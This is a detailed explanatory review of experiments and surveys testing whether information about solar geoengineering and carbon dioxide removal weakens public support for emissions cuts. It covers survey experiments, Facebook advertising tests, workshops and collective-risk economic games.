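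There was one sign of discouragement. The solar geoengineering message alone had a slightly negative estimated effect on people's belief that cutting emissions now would limit future warming, while the two messages together raised that belief by 0.079 SD. The solar geoengineering message explained that emissions cuts would not immediately cool the planet. Readers who did not also read why cuts are essential may have concluded that cuts were less useful than they had thought.

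### How small is negligible?

An equivalence test asks whether an effect is smaller than a stated size. Researchers choose the smallest effect they think would matter, for example 0.10 SD in either direction. They then test two possibilities separately, that the true effect is a fall of at least 0.10 SD and that it is a rise of at least 0.10 SD. If the data make both unlikely, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 0.10 SD.

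The Chicago result for both messages, an estimated rise in support of 0.053 SD, shows how this differs from an ordinary test. A true fall of 0.10 SD would be nearly five standard errors from that estimate, so the data firmly rule it out. A true rise of 0.10 SD would be only about 1.5 standard errors away, so the data can't exclude it. The result therefore fails an equivalence test at 0.10 SD, but only because the messages might have increased support by that much. To judge whether solar geoengineering weakens support, we need only the test for a fall, which the result passes.

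Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo planned equivalence tests before collecting their data. For all five outcomes, they ruled out effects in either direction larger than their widest limit, 0.075 in standardised regression units. This is about 0.15 SD in the units used for the Chicago results. The regression figure is smaller because it also takes account of how many people read the text. They concluded that information about solar geoengineering does not create moral hazard, or has only a negligible effect.

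The practical meaning of that limit is easier to see in the original scales:

- The share of people donating to the climate charity could have changed by up to 5 percentage points. Only about 15% donated to it at all, so a fall of that size would have removed a third of the donors.
- Clicks on the climate petition could have changed by up to 6 points, from a starting level of about 16%.
- Support for a carbon tax could have changed by up to 0.21 points, as if one person in five had moved one step down the scale.

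Many people would consider such changes important. A carbon tax that 51% of voters support would lose if two in every hundred voters changed sides.

The estimates are more informative than these wide limits. For donations, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of about 3.9. For the carbon tax, it runs from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.01, with a best estimate of a 0.08-point fall. Support for the tax and the size of donations both failed the equivalence test at a tighter limit of about 0.10 SD, because the data could not exclude a fall that large in support for the tax or a rise that large in donations.

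Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment is therefore good evidence against a large drop in support, but weaker evidence against a small one, particularly for the carbon tax. The Chicago experiment's estimates of policy support are more precise and suggest a slight increase. However, it measured only opinions, while Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also recorded what people did with real money, though only 30 pence.

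### When the description is extreme

Both of these teams described solar geoengineering in neutral terms. Raimi and colleagues tested less balanced descriptions. In the most optimistic version, Americans read that with geoengineering "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. These readers worried less about the climate and were less supportive of emissions cuts.

Later researchers disagree about whether the moderate description of geoengineering also reduced support. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say that support fell however Raimi and colleagues framed the problem, although the size and significance of the effect varied. The Chicago researchers say that the moderate description did not reduce support. Raimi and colleagues' own summary does not fully support either account. They attribute lower support to two descriptions, one of geoengineering as a major solution and one of it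 as disastrous. They call the moderate description, in which geoengineering is a partial solution, "less susceptible" to moral hazard. The safest conclusion is that they found a fall in support with the extreme descriptions and did not rule one out with the moderate description.

People given the disastrous description saw geoengineering as riskier and supported emissions cuts less. This is hard to reconcile with the alarm hypothesis, under which they should have wanted cuts as a way to avoid geoengineering. Frightening people about a fix may sometimes discourage them from supporting any climate policy.

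Raimi and colleagues also tested the Cultural Cognition Project's idea that opponents of regulation take climate change more seriously when they hear about a remedy they find more acceptable. In the project's own experiment, people read that geoengineering would work better than limits on emissions and would spare consumers and businesses heavy costs. Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering did not reduce American conservatives' scepticism that humans are changing the climate.

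It is less clear that the readers of the optimistic description made a mistake. They had no particular reason to doubt the researchers, and may have drawn a fair conclusion from a misleading text. The finding is a reason to worry about how scientists, companies and journalists describe solar geoengineering, since people who react reasonably to an exaggerated promise will still rely too much on the technology.

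### Facebook users and a large sample

To observe people outside a survey, Merk and Wagner tested in June 2018 whether Facebook users would "like" a large environmental group's page, knowing that friends could see the "like". An ordinary advertisement asked whether clean technology could help address climate change and invited people to promote "rational" or "sensible" policy. The matching advertisement asked the same about solar geoengineering. Other versions called solar geoengineering a "techno-fix" or "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action".

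About 172,000 users saw these advertisements and 3,229 liked the page. Merk and Wagner found no significant difference between the advertisements that mentioned solar geoengineering and similar ones that did not in any of four target audiences. Looking more closely at users interested in the environment, they found differences only for the advertisement attacking the oil industry. The version that mentioned solar geoengineering drew more likes from conservatives and fewer from liberals than the version that did not. They attribute this mainly to the version without solar geoengineering, which appealed particularly to liberals and put off conservatives.

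Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) reported Wagner's interpretation that an extreme presentation can produce moral hazard or its opposite, while a sensible description produces neither. Merk and Wagner's later experiments fit this interpretation less well. In 2019 they asked about 91,000 users to sign up for the group's newsletter. One message explained that solar geoengineering does not address the cause of climate change, told people not to let it distract them and asked them to help reduce emissions. Among liberals, 0.89% of those who saw this message signed up, compared with 2.06% of those who saw an ordinary message about emissions. Merk and Wagner describe the lower response as a crowding out of engagement with climate action.

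They tested nearly the same message on another 82,000 users, this time asking for a like instead of a sign-up. Liberals responded slightly more often than they did to the ordinary message, though the difference was not significant. Among moderates, the response rate rose significantly, from 2.55% to 3.56%. A general loss of interest in emissions cuts should have reduced both sign-ups and likes. The newsletter message may simply have been a poor advertisement, because it spent much of its space on an unfamiliar technology before asking for help with something else.

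A click is also hard to interpret. Another version presented solar geoengineering as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions, and asked people to support the group's work exploring it. Some people may have ignored that request because they were committed to cutting emissions. Merk and Wagner had predicted that moral hazard would make such messages more popular, so by their prediction the fall in sign-ups among liberals, to 1.25%, does not indicate moral hazard.

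The experiments reached many users, but so few responded that the results are less precise than the sample sizes suggest. The newsletter campaign produced only about 870 sign-ups, which Merk and Wagner divided among five messages and three political groups. Some comparisons in the earlier campaign were smaller still. Among users who resembled the group's most active supporters, 2.43% liked the page after the "rational" solar geoengineering advertisement and 3.32% after its ordinary counterpart. That difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 0.2 percentage points to a fall of 1.9, which would be a loss of more than half of those likes.

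Facebook also shows advertisements to people who seem likely to respond, so the users who see one message may differ from those who see another. Merk and Wagner reduced this problem by setting up separate audiences by age, sex, politics and interest in the environment, but they could not control how Facebook chose people within each audience.

### One short text about an unfamiliar idea

These researchers measured how people reacted to a few sentences, a short text or an advertisement, usually within minutes. In the Chicago experiment, about 70% of those who had read about solar geoengineering recognised that some experts see releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere as promising, compared with about 20% of those who had not. But learning that an idea exists is very different from hearing about it for years from politicians and companies, or living in a country that already uses it.

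People's first reaction to solar geoengineering may not predict their later ones. Putting sulphur in the stratosphere sounds strange and dangerous, which could explain why people become more worried when they first hear of it. If they grow used to the idea and nothing goes wrong, the worry might fade and leave them believing that scientists have a solution. Familiarity could equally make them more aware of the drawbacks. Researchers would have to survey the same people again after repeated exposure to find out.

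Weak exposure also makes a study more likely to find no effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that they may have made the text about solar geoengineering too subtle, or tired their participants, by including other topics to hide the study's purpose. However, fewer than 4% of participants failed the comprehension questions. The text was neutral, to resemble ordinary news coverage, so their results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a sustained advertising campaign.

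Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Germany. The results may not hold in countries where people face greater danger from heat, have contributed less to emissions or have different reasons to trust or distrust their governments.

### Fearing that other people will do less

Corner and Pidgeon pointed out that expecting others to lose their motivation is different from losing one's own. Surveys on whether solar geoengineering would make people less willing to cut emissions measure what respondents expect of others, and respondents' own behaviour may be quite different. Merk and Wagner note that several early surveys pointed to possible moral hazard, but that studies of this kind are vulnerable to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

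Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about solar geoengineering and carbon removal. People in the poorer countries of the Global South supported these technologies more than people in richer countries did, but were also more concerned that the technologies would undermine emissions cuts. Fear of moral hazard can therefore coexist with support for the technology, and it is weak evidence of whether the people who express it would cut their own emissions less.

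The expectation could still do harm if it is wrong, because a government that thinks voters have lost interest may abandon a carbon tax they would have accepted. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) found that participants playing policymakers in a laboratory game expected citizens to slacken more than the citizens actually did.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo collected data that could show whether reading about solar geoengineering widens this gap. They asked people to predict what share of the other participants would choose each response on the carbon tax and on reducing emissions. If those who had read about solar geoengineering predicted less support from others, that would suggest the text made them expect others to do less, even though their own answers had barely changed. The researchers used the predictions only to calculate a bonus for honest answers and did not report that comparison.

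## What survey experiments on carbon removal found

If any climate fix makes people complacent, carbon removal is more likely to do so than solar geoengineering. Planting trees is familiar, and a machine that filters carbon dioxide out of the air seems less dangerous than a layer of particles in the stratosphere. Removal also addresses the cause of warming, so people have better grounds for seeing it as a replacement for emissions cuts. It is already part of official policy too, since many governments aim for "net zero", which lets some emissions continue if someone removes an equal amount of carbon dioxide.

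### A lower sense of threat

Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kimberly Wolske and colleagues tested this on 984 American adults in a study published in 2017. They wanted to know whether reading about removal would reassure people or alarm them. Each test group read one of four texts:

- carbon removal in general, with no mention of particular methods
- reforestation
- bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground
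- direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air

A comparison group read none of them. The researchers measured how threatening people found climate change and how strongly they supported policies to cut emissions.

Reading about carbon removal in general, bioenergy or direct air capture lowered people's sense of threat, and people who felt less threatened supported emissions cuts less. The researchers concluded that learning about these kinds of removal indirectly reduces support for cuts. The link between threat and support was strongest among conservatives, but Wolske told the University of Chicago, where she works, that she was surprised to find it among moderates and liberals as well.

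Reading about reforestation had no such indirect effect, and it directly increased conservatives' support for cuts. Participants may already have known that trees absorb carbon, in which case the text gave them no new reason to feel less threatened. Another possible reason is that trees seem natural. Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, found that Americans are more supportive of technologies they see as natural. But that finding concerns support for the technologies themselves and doesn't explain why reading about trees left people's sense of threat unchanged.

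### Why an indirect effect is weaker evidence

The 2017 result comes from a mediation analysis, which tries to show how a cause works by splitting its effect into steps. Here the text changes readers' sense of threat, which changes their support for cuts. Multiplying the effects at these two steps gives the indirect effect. The direct effect is any other effect the text has on support. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, the difference in support between those who read the text and those who didn't.

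Suppose the text lowers the sense of threat by 0.2 points, and support for cuts is 0.5 points lower among people who feel one point less threatened. The indirect effect is then a 0.1-point fall in support. If average support is the same in both groups, the estimated direct effect will be a 0.1-point rise, which cancels out the fall.

Only the first step is a randomised result, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about removal but not who felt threatened. Someone who distrusts government may both play down climate change and oppose regulation, and a change in how threatened they feel might not affect their support at all. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who dislike emissions cuts talk themselves out of worrying.

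In the example, suppose distrust of government explains half of the link between threat and support. The true indirect effect is then a fall of 0.05 points, and the true direct effect is a rise of 0.05, because the total is still zero. If distrust explains the whole link, both effects disappear. A mistake about the second step therefore creates two false findings, a harmful indirect effect and a helpful direct effect that offsets it. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that positive direct effects partly offset the indirect ones in some cases. Those direct effects may reflect a real second reaction to the text, or they may come from overestimating how much the sense of threat matters.

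The finding about conservatives has the same weakness. The researchers' main model allowed politics to affect how strongly threat predicted support, but not how much the text lowered the sense of threat. So the result doesn't show that carbon removal reassures conservatives more than it reassures liberals.

Researchers still have a reason to look at indirect effects, because small changes in support are hard to detect. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 197 people. An unadjusted comparison between two of them would then have a margin of error of about ±0.2 SD and could easily miss a fall of 0.1 SD. An indirect effect can also be real when the total effect is zero, and it might matter later if the reaction that offsets it fades. But a government that wants to know whether talking about removal will reduce support for a carbon tax needs the total effect.

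### The same team tries again

Five years later, the same researchers published two more experiments in *Moral hazard or not?* (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022). They suspected that earlier studies had disagreed because only some of their texts described the damage from climate change. The first experiment, part of a national survey, tested a message about carbon removal alone. In the second, they divided people into four groups to separate the effect of reading about removal from the effect of reading about heatwaves, floods and rising seas.

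Most results showed that reading about carbon removal had no effect on support for emissions cuts. In the first experiment, support may have fallen very slightly, but this depended on whether the researchers adjusted for political ideology, which makes the result fragile in a randomised experiment. They found no sign that reading about removal alarmed people into supporting cuts. In CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), a news item from a policy centre at the University of Michigan, Hart advised communicators not to be "overly concerned" about the effect on support.

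The second experiment addresses a problem in the solar geoengineering studies, where a reminder of climate change could hide complacency. It compared people who read about both climate damage and carbon removal with people who read only about the damage. If the reminder had been hiding complacency, support should have been lower among those who also read about removal, but reading about it made very little difference.

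Hart and colleagues also reported that the description of climate damage raised people's sense of threat and, indirectly, their support for policy. This is another mediation result, so it deserves the same caution as the 2017 one. Their finding on removal is stronger evidence because it concerns the total effect. They had also previously published the opposite conclusion, so a wish to protect their earlier work can't explain this finding.

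Merk and Wagner's Facebook advertisements about carbon removal, like those about solar geoengineering, mostly had little effect.

### Four ways to describe direct air capture

The effect may depend on what people think removal is for. A promise to remove future emissions might compete with cutting them, while removing carbon dioxide already in the air does not. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, tested this distinction on 2,891 Americans, who answered a short survey to get past a website's paywall.

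Everyone in the main analysis first read a brief explanation of direct air capture. Some then read that it was essential for halting warming in time, and others that the need for it depended on how fast the world cut fossil fuel use over the next ten years. Separately, Sloot and Bostrom told some people that direct air capture could remove past emissions, told others that it could stop future emissions from adding to the total, and told the rest nothing about timing. Combining these variations gave nine groups.

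The researchers expected the "dependent" and "future" descriptions to lower support for direct air capture, because both draw attention to a possible conflict with emissions cuts. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Timing | Nothing about necessity | Essential | Dependent on cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about timing | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Past emissions | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
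| Future emissions | 4.05 | 4.17 | 4.15 |

The "future" description on its own lowered support by 0.35 points (0.19 SD), as the researchers had predicted. They had expected the "essential" description to raise support, but it lowered support by 0.33 points.

A simpler explanation may be that reading any further claim about an unfamiliar technology made people warier. In the table, the people who read no extra statement were the most supportive, and average support was lower in all eight other groups. Averaged across the three columns, the "past" and "future" groups scored almost the same, 4.14 and 4.13. Anyone who read an extra statement also had to say how far they agreed with it, and that alone could have made them more critical.

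They also asked people to divide a single public budget between removing carbon dioxide and improving renewable energy and energy efficiency. This question is more relevant here, because people can support direct air capture without reducing their support for cuts. On a scale where 4 meant an equal split and higher numbers meant more for removal, the average was 3.61, a slight preference for renewables and efficiency. None of the descriptions changed this significantly. They lowered the average by an estimated 0.06 to 0.14 points, each with a margin of error of about 0.27 points (0.16 SD), so a large shift of money towards removal is unlikely. The experiment can't show whether hearing about direct air capture at all draws money away from renewables, because everyone in the main analysis had heard about it.

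People who were more worried about climate change tended to support direct air capture more (a correlation of 0.44), but gave it a slightly smaller share of the budget. The 43% who already knew that machines could remove carbon dioxide from the air also supported it more and gave it less money. Sloot and Bostrom conclude that people think differently when they have to make a trade-off. Researchers who ask only whether people like carbon removal could therefore mistake concern about the climate for a wish to replace emissions cuts.

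Surprisingly, people who expected direct air capture to prolong the use of fossil fuels tended to support it more (a correlation of 0.39). They may have thought its benefits outweighed this drawback. But acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could also explain the link, since both questions used rating scales. On the budget question, which did not ask people to agree or disagree, those who expected fossil fuels to last longer allocated very slightly less money to removal.

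### Support that comes from doubt

So far complacency has meant feeling safer, but people may also favour carbon removal while still worried, because they don't believe that emissions cuts will happen. *Carbon removal support is tempered by concerns over whether biological methods are worth it* (Cox, Waller and colleagues, 2025) found this in day-long workshops with 60 people in Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh and London.

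They asked participants whether carbon removal should meet none, 10%, 25% or 50% of their country's climate target, with emissions cuts meeting the rest. Near the start, most participants chose 50%. They thought of emissions cuts almost entirely as changes in personal behaviour and considered these too difficult. One participant called cutting emissions "such a hard task for everyday life". They hardly mentioned polluting industries. Removal, by contrast, seemed like something governments and companies could take care of.

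The groups then spent nearly two hours on three methods: turning plant matter into a charcoal called biochar, restoring peatland, and growing crops that store carbon. Participants asked whether the methods would remove more carbon than they released, how long the carbon would stay stored, and whether the land should be used for housing instead. By the end, some had lowered their expectations, but most still rejected the options with little or no removal. They remained more doubtful about emissions cuts than about removal.

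*Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods* (Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of acceptance and criticism among people taking a six-week online course. Only 29 people completed matching surveys before and after the course, and all had chosen to study the subject.

The workshops do not show that carbon removal made anyone less willing to support emissions cuts. Cox and colleagues had no comparison group that discussed cuts without hearing about removal, and participants seem to have turned to removal because they were already pessimistic about cuts. Several groups suggested using removal to give reluctant people time to adapt, so that more difficult cuts would be easier to introduce later.

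The large numbers should also be interpreted with care, because offering the 50% option may have made it seem plausible. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it was "essentially completely unrealistic", and Britain's own scenarios are closer to 17%, excluding tree planting. Participants had no way of knowing this, so choosing 50% was not careless. But if voters really expect this much removal, they are relying on it too much by the test set out earlier, even though they don't feel safe.

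Americans seem to expect carbon removal to help the shift away from fossil fuels. Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, surveyed 1,488 adults about laws to support removal. They generally expected these laws to make the country use less fossil fuel and more renewable energy. She concludes that if politicians are using removal to avoid cutting emissions, the public shows little awareness of it.

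This is reassuring about what people want, but less so about what they believe removal will do. A law that pays for removal does not in itself close a coal plant, and someone who expects it to may see less need for a law that would. Respondents also often named cleaner air as a benefit, though most removal methods can't provide it.

Scott-Buechler's survey randomly varied who backed the law. Support rose when an environmental group endorsed it and fell when a fossil fuel company did. Republican sponsors increased support among Republicans but reduced it overall. Almost 90% of respondents thought developers should at least consult the communities where they build, and public ownership was twice as popular as private ownership. These results suggest that an oil company may have trouble selling removal to the general public as an alternative to cutting emissions. They don't show whether a more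 trusted messenger could do so.

The latest review of this research is *Perceptions and communication* (Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the third *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report. It covers 75 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Bellamy and colleagues describe the evidence on moral hazard as mixed and say researchers now give it less attention than costs and good governance. But they were mainly assessing what shapes attitudes to removal, including whether people dislike it because they fear it will delay emissions cuts. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show that the evidence is mixed on whether removal reduces support for cuts. The experiments by Hart and colleagues bear more directly on that question.

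### Saying that "we need both"

Scientists and companies often try to prevent complacency by saying that the world needs both carbon removal and emissions cuts. Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley (2026), in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, argue that this assurance is empty unless it makes clear how much each should contribute.

A country that emits 100 units a year could reach net zero by cutting 90 units and removing 10, or by cutting 50 and removing 50. If it manages to remove only 10 units, the first plan still succeeds, but the second leaves net emissions of 40 units a year.

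Markusson and colleagues arrange public statements from vague to precise. Some of the vague ones present removal as a way to buy time, while others call for both removal and emissions cuts. Carbonfuture, a company that runs a market for carbon removal, compares the atmosphere to a bath and says we must turn off the tap and also unplug the drain, without indicating which matters more. Clearer statements call for "rapid and deep" cuts alongside removal, and even clearer ones put cuts first. The Swiss environment office, for example, says that removal has limited potential and that avoiding emissions remains the central element of its policy.

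Markusson and colleagues think putting emissions cuts first is not enough. They want communicators to also explain why removal can make only a small contribution, which emissions may remain and when the others must end. They praise a statement by the Club of Rome, an international think tank, that limiting warming to 1.5°C means ending the use of coal without carbon capture by 2050 and reducing oil and gas use by 60% to 90%. It is harder for an oil company to adopt such a statement without changing its plans.

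Bellamy and colleagues examined 244 articles on carbon removal from eight American, British and Australian newspapers. About 86% mentioned the need to reduce emissions, and fewer than 5% presented removal as an alternative. But only about half stressed the importance of emissions cuts relative to removal.

The criticism of the slogan is logically right, since a statement that fits almost any plan can't rule out a bad one. Whether more precise wording would change public opinion is uncertain. Markusson and colleagues make an argument but don't test it experimentally. The nearest test comes from Sloot and Bostrom, who told people in their "dependent" description that rapid cuts now would mean relying less on removal later. This had no significant effect on how people divided the budget, but the description gave no amounts.

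Numbers alone may not help either. Cox and colleagues gave their participants exact shares, and most chose the largest amount of removal on offer. People would also need to know how much removal is feasible, and specialists disagree about that. Markusson and colleagues admit that some exaggeration is almost unavoidable when people are trying to start a new industry. They don't expect better wording to solve the problem, and also call for regulation and for separate targets for cuts and removal, so that promises of one can't be used to hide a shortfall in the other.

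## Experiments in which people can choose the fix

Participants in the survey experiments read about solar geoengineering or carbon removal but could not use either, and their answers did not affect anyone else's money. Economists and political scientists have built games in which members of a small group receive real money that they could all lose in a simulated disaster. Players decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster, and in some versions they can also use a technical fix. How much each player takes home depends on what the rest of the group does.

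That dependence can change how people respond to a fix. Someone who expects a neighbour to use it may save their money, because the neighbour will solve the problem for free. If the fix is dangerous, the same person may spend more, so that the neighbour has no reason to use it. A survey of people answering alone would miss both reactions.

### One round, step by step

Researchers call these games collective-risk social dilemmas. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member is tempted to leave the cost to the others. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, used these rules:

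1. Four players receive tokens that they can later exchange for money. In the simplest version each starts with 50.
2. Each player privately decides how many tokens to put into a group account. These contributions stand for emissions cuts.
3. Every token in the account protects 1% of what each player has left. If the account reaches 100 tokens, everything is safe and the round ends.
4. If the group falls short, each player decides whether to use a free technical fix, which stands for solar geoengineering. One player is enough to impose it on all four.
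5. If the fix works, everyone keeps all their remaining tokens. If it fails, everyone loses everything, including the part that contributions had protected. Players know the chance of success before they contribute.

In a round without the fix, if each player gives 10 tokens, the account holds 40, so each keeps 40% of their remaining 40 tokens, or 16. If each gives 25, the account reaches 100 and each keeps 25, which is the best the group can do. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give 25 keeps 75% of 50 tokens, or 37.5, and the others end up with fewer than 19 each. When each gives 10, nobody can gain by changing their contribution alone.

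When the fix is available, a group whose members have given 10 tokens each can accept a guaranteed 16 tokens per player or gamble for 40. A player who cares only about average winnings will gamble if the chance of success is above 40%. Anyone who expects the group to gamble has no reason to contribute, because the fix will save or destroy everything regardless of what is in the account. If the fix has a 90% chance of success, players who give nothing and use it average 45 tokens each, compared with 25 under full cooperation. Giving less because a good fix is available would therefore not be a mistake in this game.

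### Better fixes, smaller contributions

The results of Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, bear most directly on the moral hazard debate. They varied how much climate damage solar geoengineering could prevent and how certain its effects were. Having the technology generally led players to contribute more to emissions cuts, but contributions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain.

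Contributions were higher among players who had the fix than among those who did not, but lower with better fixes than with worse ones. Both can be true at once. If a poor fix raises contributions from 40 to 60 and a better one raises them only to 50, the better fix weakens cuts compared with the poor one but still strengthens them compared with no fix. A further improvement might take contributions below 40. So the question of whether solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts may have no single answer, even for the same people under the same rules.

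This also affects how far to trust the survey experiments. People who read a balanced description of solar geoengineering learn about a fix with doubtful benefits and worrying side effects. Judging by the game, such a fix should do little to weaken support for emissions cuts and might strengthen it, but support could fall if the technology came to look effective and safe.

The average also combined opposite responses within the groups. Players who stood to benefit most from solar geoengineering tended to reduce their contributions, while those vulnerable to its effects contributed more to limit its role. Countries might respond in the same way. A country suffering from extreme heat might relax its emissions cuts because it expects to gain from cooling, while one that fears disrupted rainfall might try harder to cut emissions. But a vulnerable country with few emissions has little left to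 cut, so the net effect on the climate would depend on whether the large emitters expected to gain or lose.

### Why a risky fix raised contributions

The 2023 game helps explain the pattern because Cherry and colleagues used four chances of success. They recruited 104 people, 56 of whom played without the fix and 48 with it. Each person played 12 rounds, in groups that changed every round. Players sometimes started with equal amounts and sometimes with unequal ones, but each group always had 200 tokens. The table combines these versions. Its second column gives the average winnings per player if nobody contributes and someone uses the fix.

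| Chance that the fix works | Average winnings from relying on it | Average group contribution | Groups reaching 100 tokens | Players using the fix when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix available | – | 78 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 15 | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 25 | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 45 | 65 | 8% | 80% |

Contributions rose significantly at every chance of success except 90%, where they fell from 78 to 65 tokens, a difference that was not statistically significant. In theory, players who cared only about average winnings would instead have contributed the same amount as without a fix when its odds were poor, and nothing when its odds were better.

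Cherry and colleagues suggest that players contributed more because they feared that one member would gamble with everyone's money. The last column of the table shows that this fear was justified. At even odds, 15% of players used the fix after their group fell short. If each of four members has a 15% chance of using it, at least one will use it in nearly half of the groups that fall short. By then the typical group had protected most of its tokens, so using the fix was a bad bet even for the player who chose it.

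When the fix had a 90% chance of working, people relied on it less than they would have if they had only wanted the highest average winnings. They still contributed about 16 tokens each. Once someone used the fix, as someone nearly always would at these odds, those tokens protected nothing unless the account reached 100. The players lost money, on average, by contributing more than a reliable fix required, whereas critics of geoengineering fear that people will trust a fix too much. The players may have wanted to avoid the 10% chance of losing everything, although only one group in twelve contributed enough to do so.

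When players started with unequal amounts, the increase came mainly from the richer ones, while the poorer players, with 25 or 33 tokens, barely changed what they gave. That is more encouraging than the reverse, since richer countries can usually afford larger emissions cuts. But all players faced the same risk from the fix, so the game cannot show what happens when richer players expect to benefit from it and poorer ones expect to be harmed by it.

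The experiment had dozens of players and many rounds but only six sessions, three with the fix and three without. People who keep meeting in new groups learn from one another, so a few unusually generous players can raise contributions throughout a session. Cherry and colleagues adjusted their estimates for repeated decisions, but six sessions give limited protection against chance differences of this kind.

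A game without the gamble produced a similar result. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 American students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of experimental money per round. The fix was free and its effects were certain, but it could not remove all the damage. Players preferred different amounts of the fix, and too much was as harmful as too little. The largest amount any player chose applied to the whole group.

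Nobody had the fix in the first five rounds, and the students in both halves of the experiment invested about 48 units each in preventing damage. Over the next ten rounds, those who still had no fix invested an average of 33 units, while those who now had one invested 41. Investment fell in both halves, as it usually does when people repeat such games, but the fix seems to have slowed the decline. Any change of rules after the fifth round might also have renewed players' interest.

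The students had good reason to worry about one another, because they used about 25% more of the fix than was best for the group. In four out of five cases, the player who preferred the highest amount caused the overuse. Investing more in prevention reduced the need for the fix, which limited how much harm that player could do.

This motive exists only if the fix could hurt people who did not choose it. A machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air gives a neighbouring country much less to fear, so there is no reason to expect the same increase in emissions cuts. The rules of the 2023 experiment also made prevention unusually attractive, because a group that contributed 100 tokens ruled out the gamble. Deep emissions cuts weaken the case for solar geoengineering, but they don't give governments the same assurance, because another country could still use it.

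### Policymakers who expected complacency

In these games every player could both contribute and use the fix. In most countries, though, governments decide on technology and citizens decide how much sacrifice to accept. Andrews, Delton and Kline separated the two roles in an experiment published in 2022, which they describe in *Climate Games* (2024).

Four "citizens" each started with 100 tokens, each worth one US cent. They would lose everything in a disaster unless they contributed 160 tokens between them to prevent it. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could not contribute but would also lose money in a disaster. The policymaker learned whether geoengineering had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of preventing the disaster, then decided whether to use it. Geoengineering cost nothing and could not make matters worse. Citizens learned whether the policymaker had used it, then decided how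 much to give. They did not know its chance of success or whether it had worked.

Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a follow-up experiment, half the citizens did not know the range of possible odds that geoengineering would work, so they could imagine that it was almost certain to. Even so, contributions averaged about 50 tokens per citizen in every condition, only very slightly lower than in a group that never heard of geoengineering.

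Policymakers, however, behaved as if they expected geoengineering to make citizens complacent. When it had a 90% chance of success, 99% of them used it, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. Andrews and colleagues call this "moral hazard anticipation". A policymaker who feared complacency would hold back a fix that was likely to fail, because the group would still need the citizens' money, but would use one that was likely to work whatever the citizens did.

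Withholding an unreliable fix can make sense even if a policymaker expects it to make citizens only slightly complacent. Suppose citizens have an 80% chance of raising enough money if they hear nothing about a fix. Using a fix with a 10% chance of working raises the group's chance of survival to 82% if citizens give as much as before. But if news of the fix lowers their chance of raising enough to 77%, the group's chance of survival falls to about 79%, and withholding the fix would have been better. If the fix had a 50% chance of working, withholding it would make sense only if the news lowered the citizens' chance of raising enough to below 60%.

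So the policymakers' reluctance to use a weak fix does not show that they expected citizens to stop trying, and the group lost little by going without it. Andrews and colleagues inferred that expectation from the policymakers' choices, but some players may not have bothered with a fix that would probably fail, or may have disliked the idea of geoengineering. Still, the instructions made clear that using the fix was free and harmless, so it remains plausible that policymakers avoided it because they expected citizens to become complacent.

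The result for citizens also applies only to a fix of unknown quality. Andrews and colleagues define moral hazard as excessive optimism, and they set the payoffs so that a citizen who judged the odds sensibly would still contribute. If the other three give 40 tokens each, a fourth who also gives 40 is sure to keep 60. One who gives nothing keeps 100 only if the fix works, an average of 50 at even odds. A citizen who knew that the chance was 90% could expect 90 tokens by giving nothing. The experiment therefore found no excessive optimism about an uncertain fix, but it did not test how citizens would respond to one they knew was likely to work. Cherry and colleagues' games did test that, and contributions fell.

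Andrews and colleagues conclude that worry about moral hazard should not delay safe and effective geoengineering. Their evidence better supports the more modest claim that leaders can underestimate the public and so waste a useful option. If a safe and effective fix existed, people would have more reason to rely on it than the citizens in this game had.

### A fix that nobody fears

In six survey experiments published in 2019, American researchers tested a mild environmental policy that comes closer to the cheap, reassuring fix critics have in mind. The policy was a "nudge", a measure that steers choices without forcing anyone. Electricity companies would automatically enrol households in renewable energy plans, and anyone who objected could opt out. The researchers wanted to know whether offering this nudge would reduce support for a carbon tax of $40 a tonne, a much more effective but more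 costly policy. The decisions were hypothetical and didn't affect participants' earnings, but participants did choose which policies they would introduce.

In the first experiment, 70% of respondents chose the tax when the only alternative was to do nothing. When the options were the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. Across all the environmental experiments, support fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, a much larger effect than in most of the surveys on solar geoengineering.

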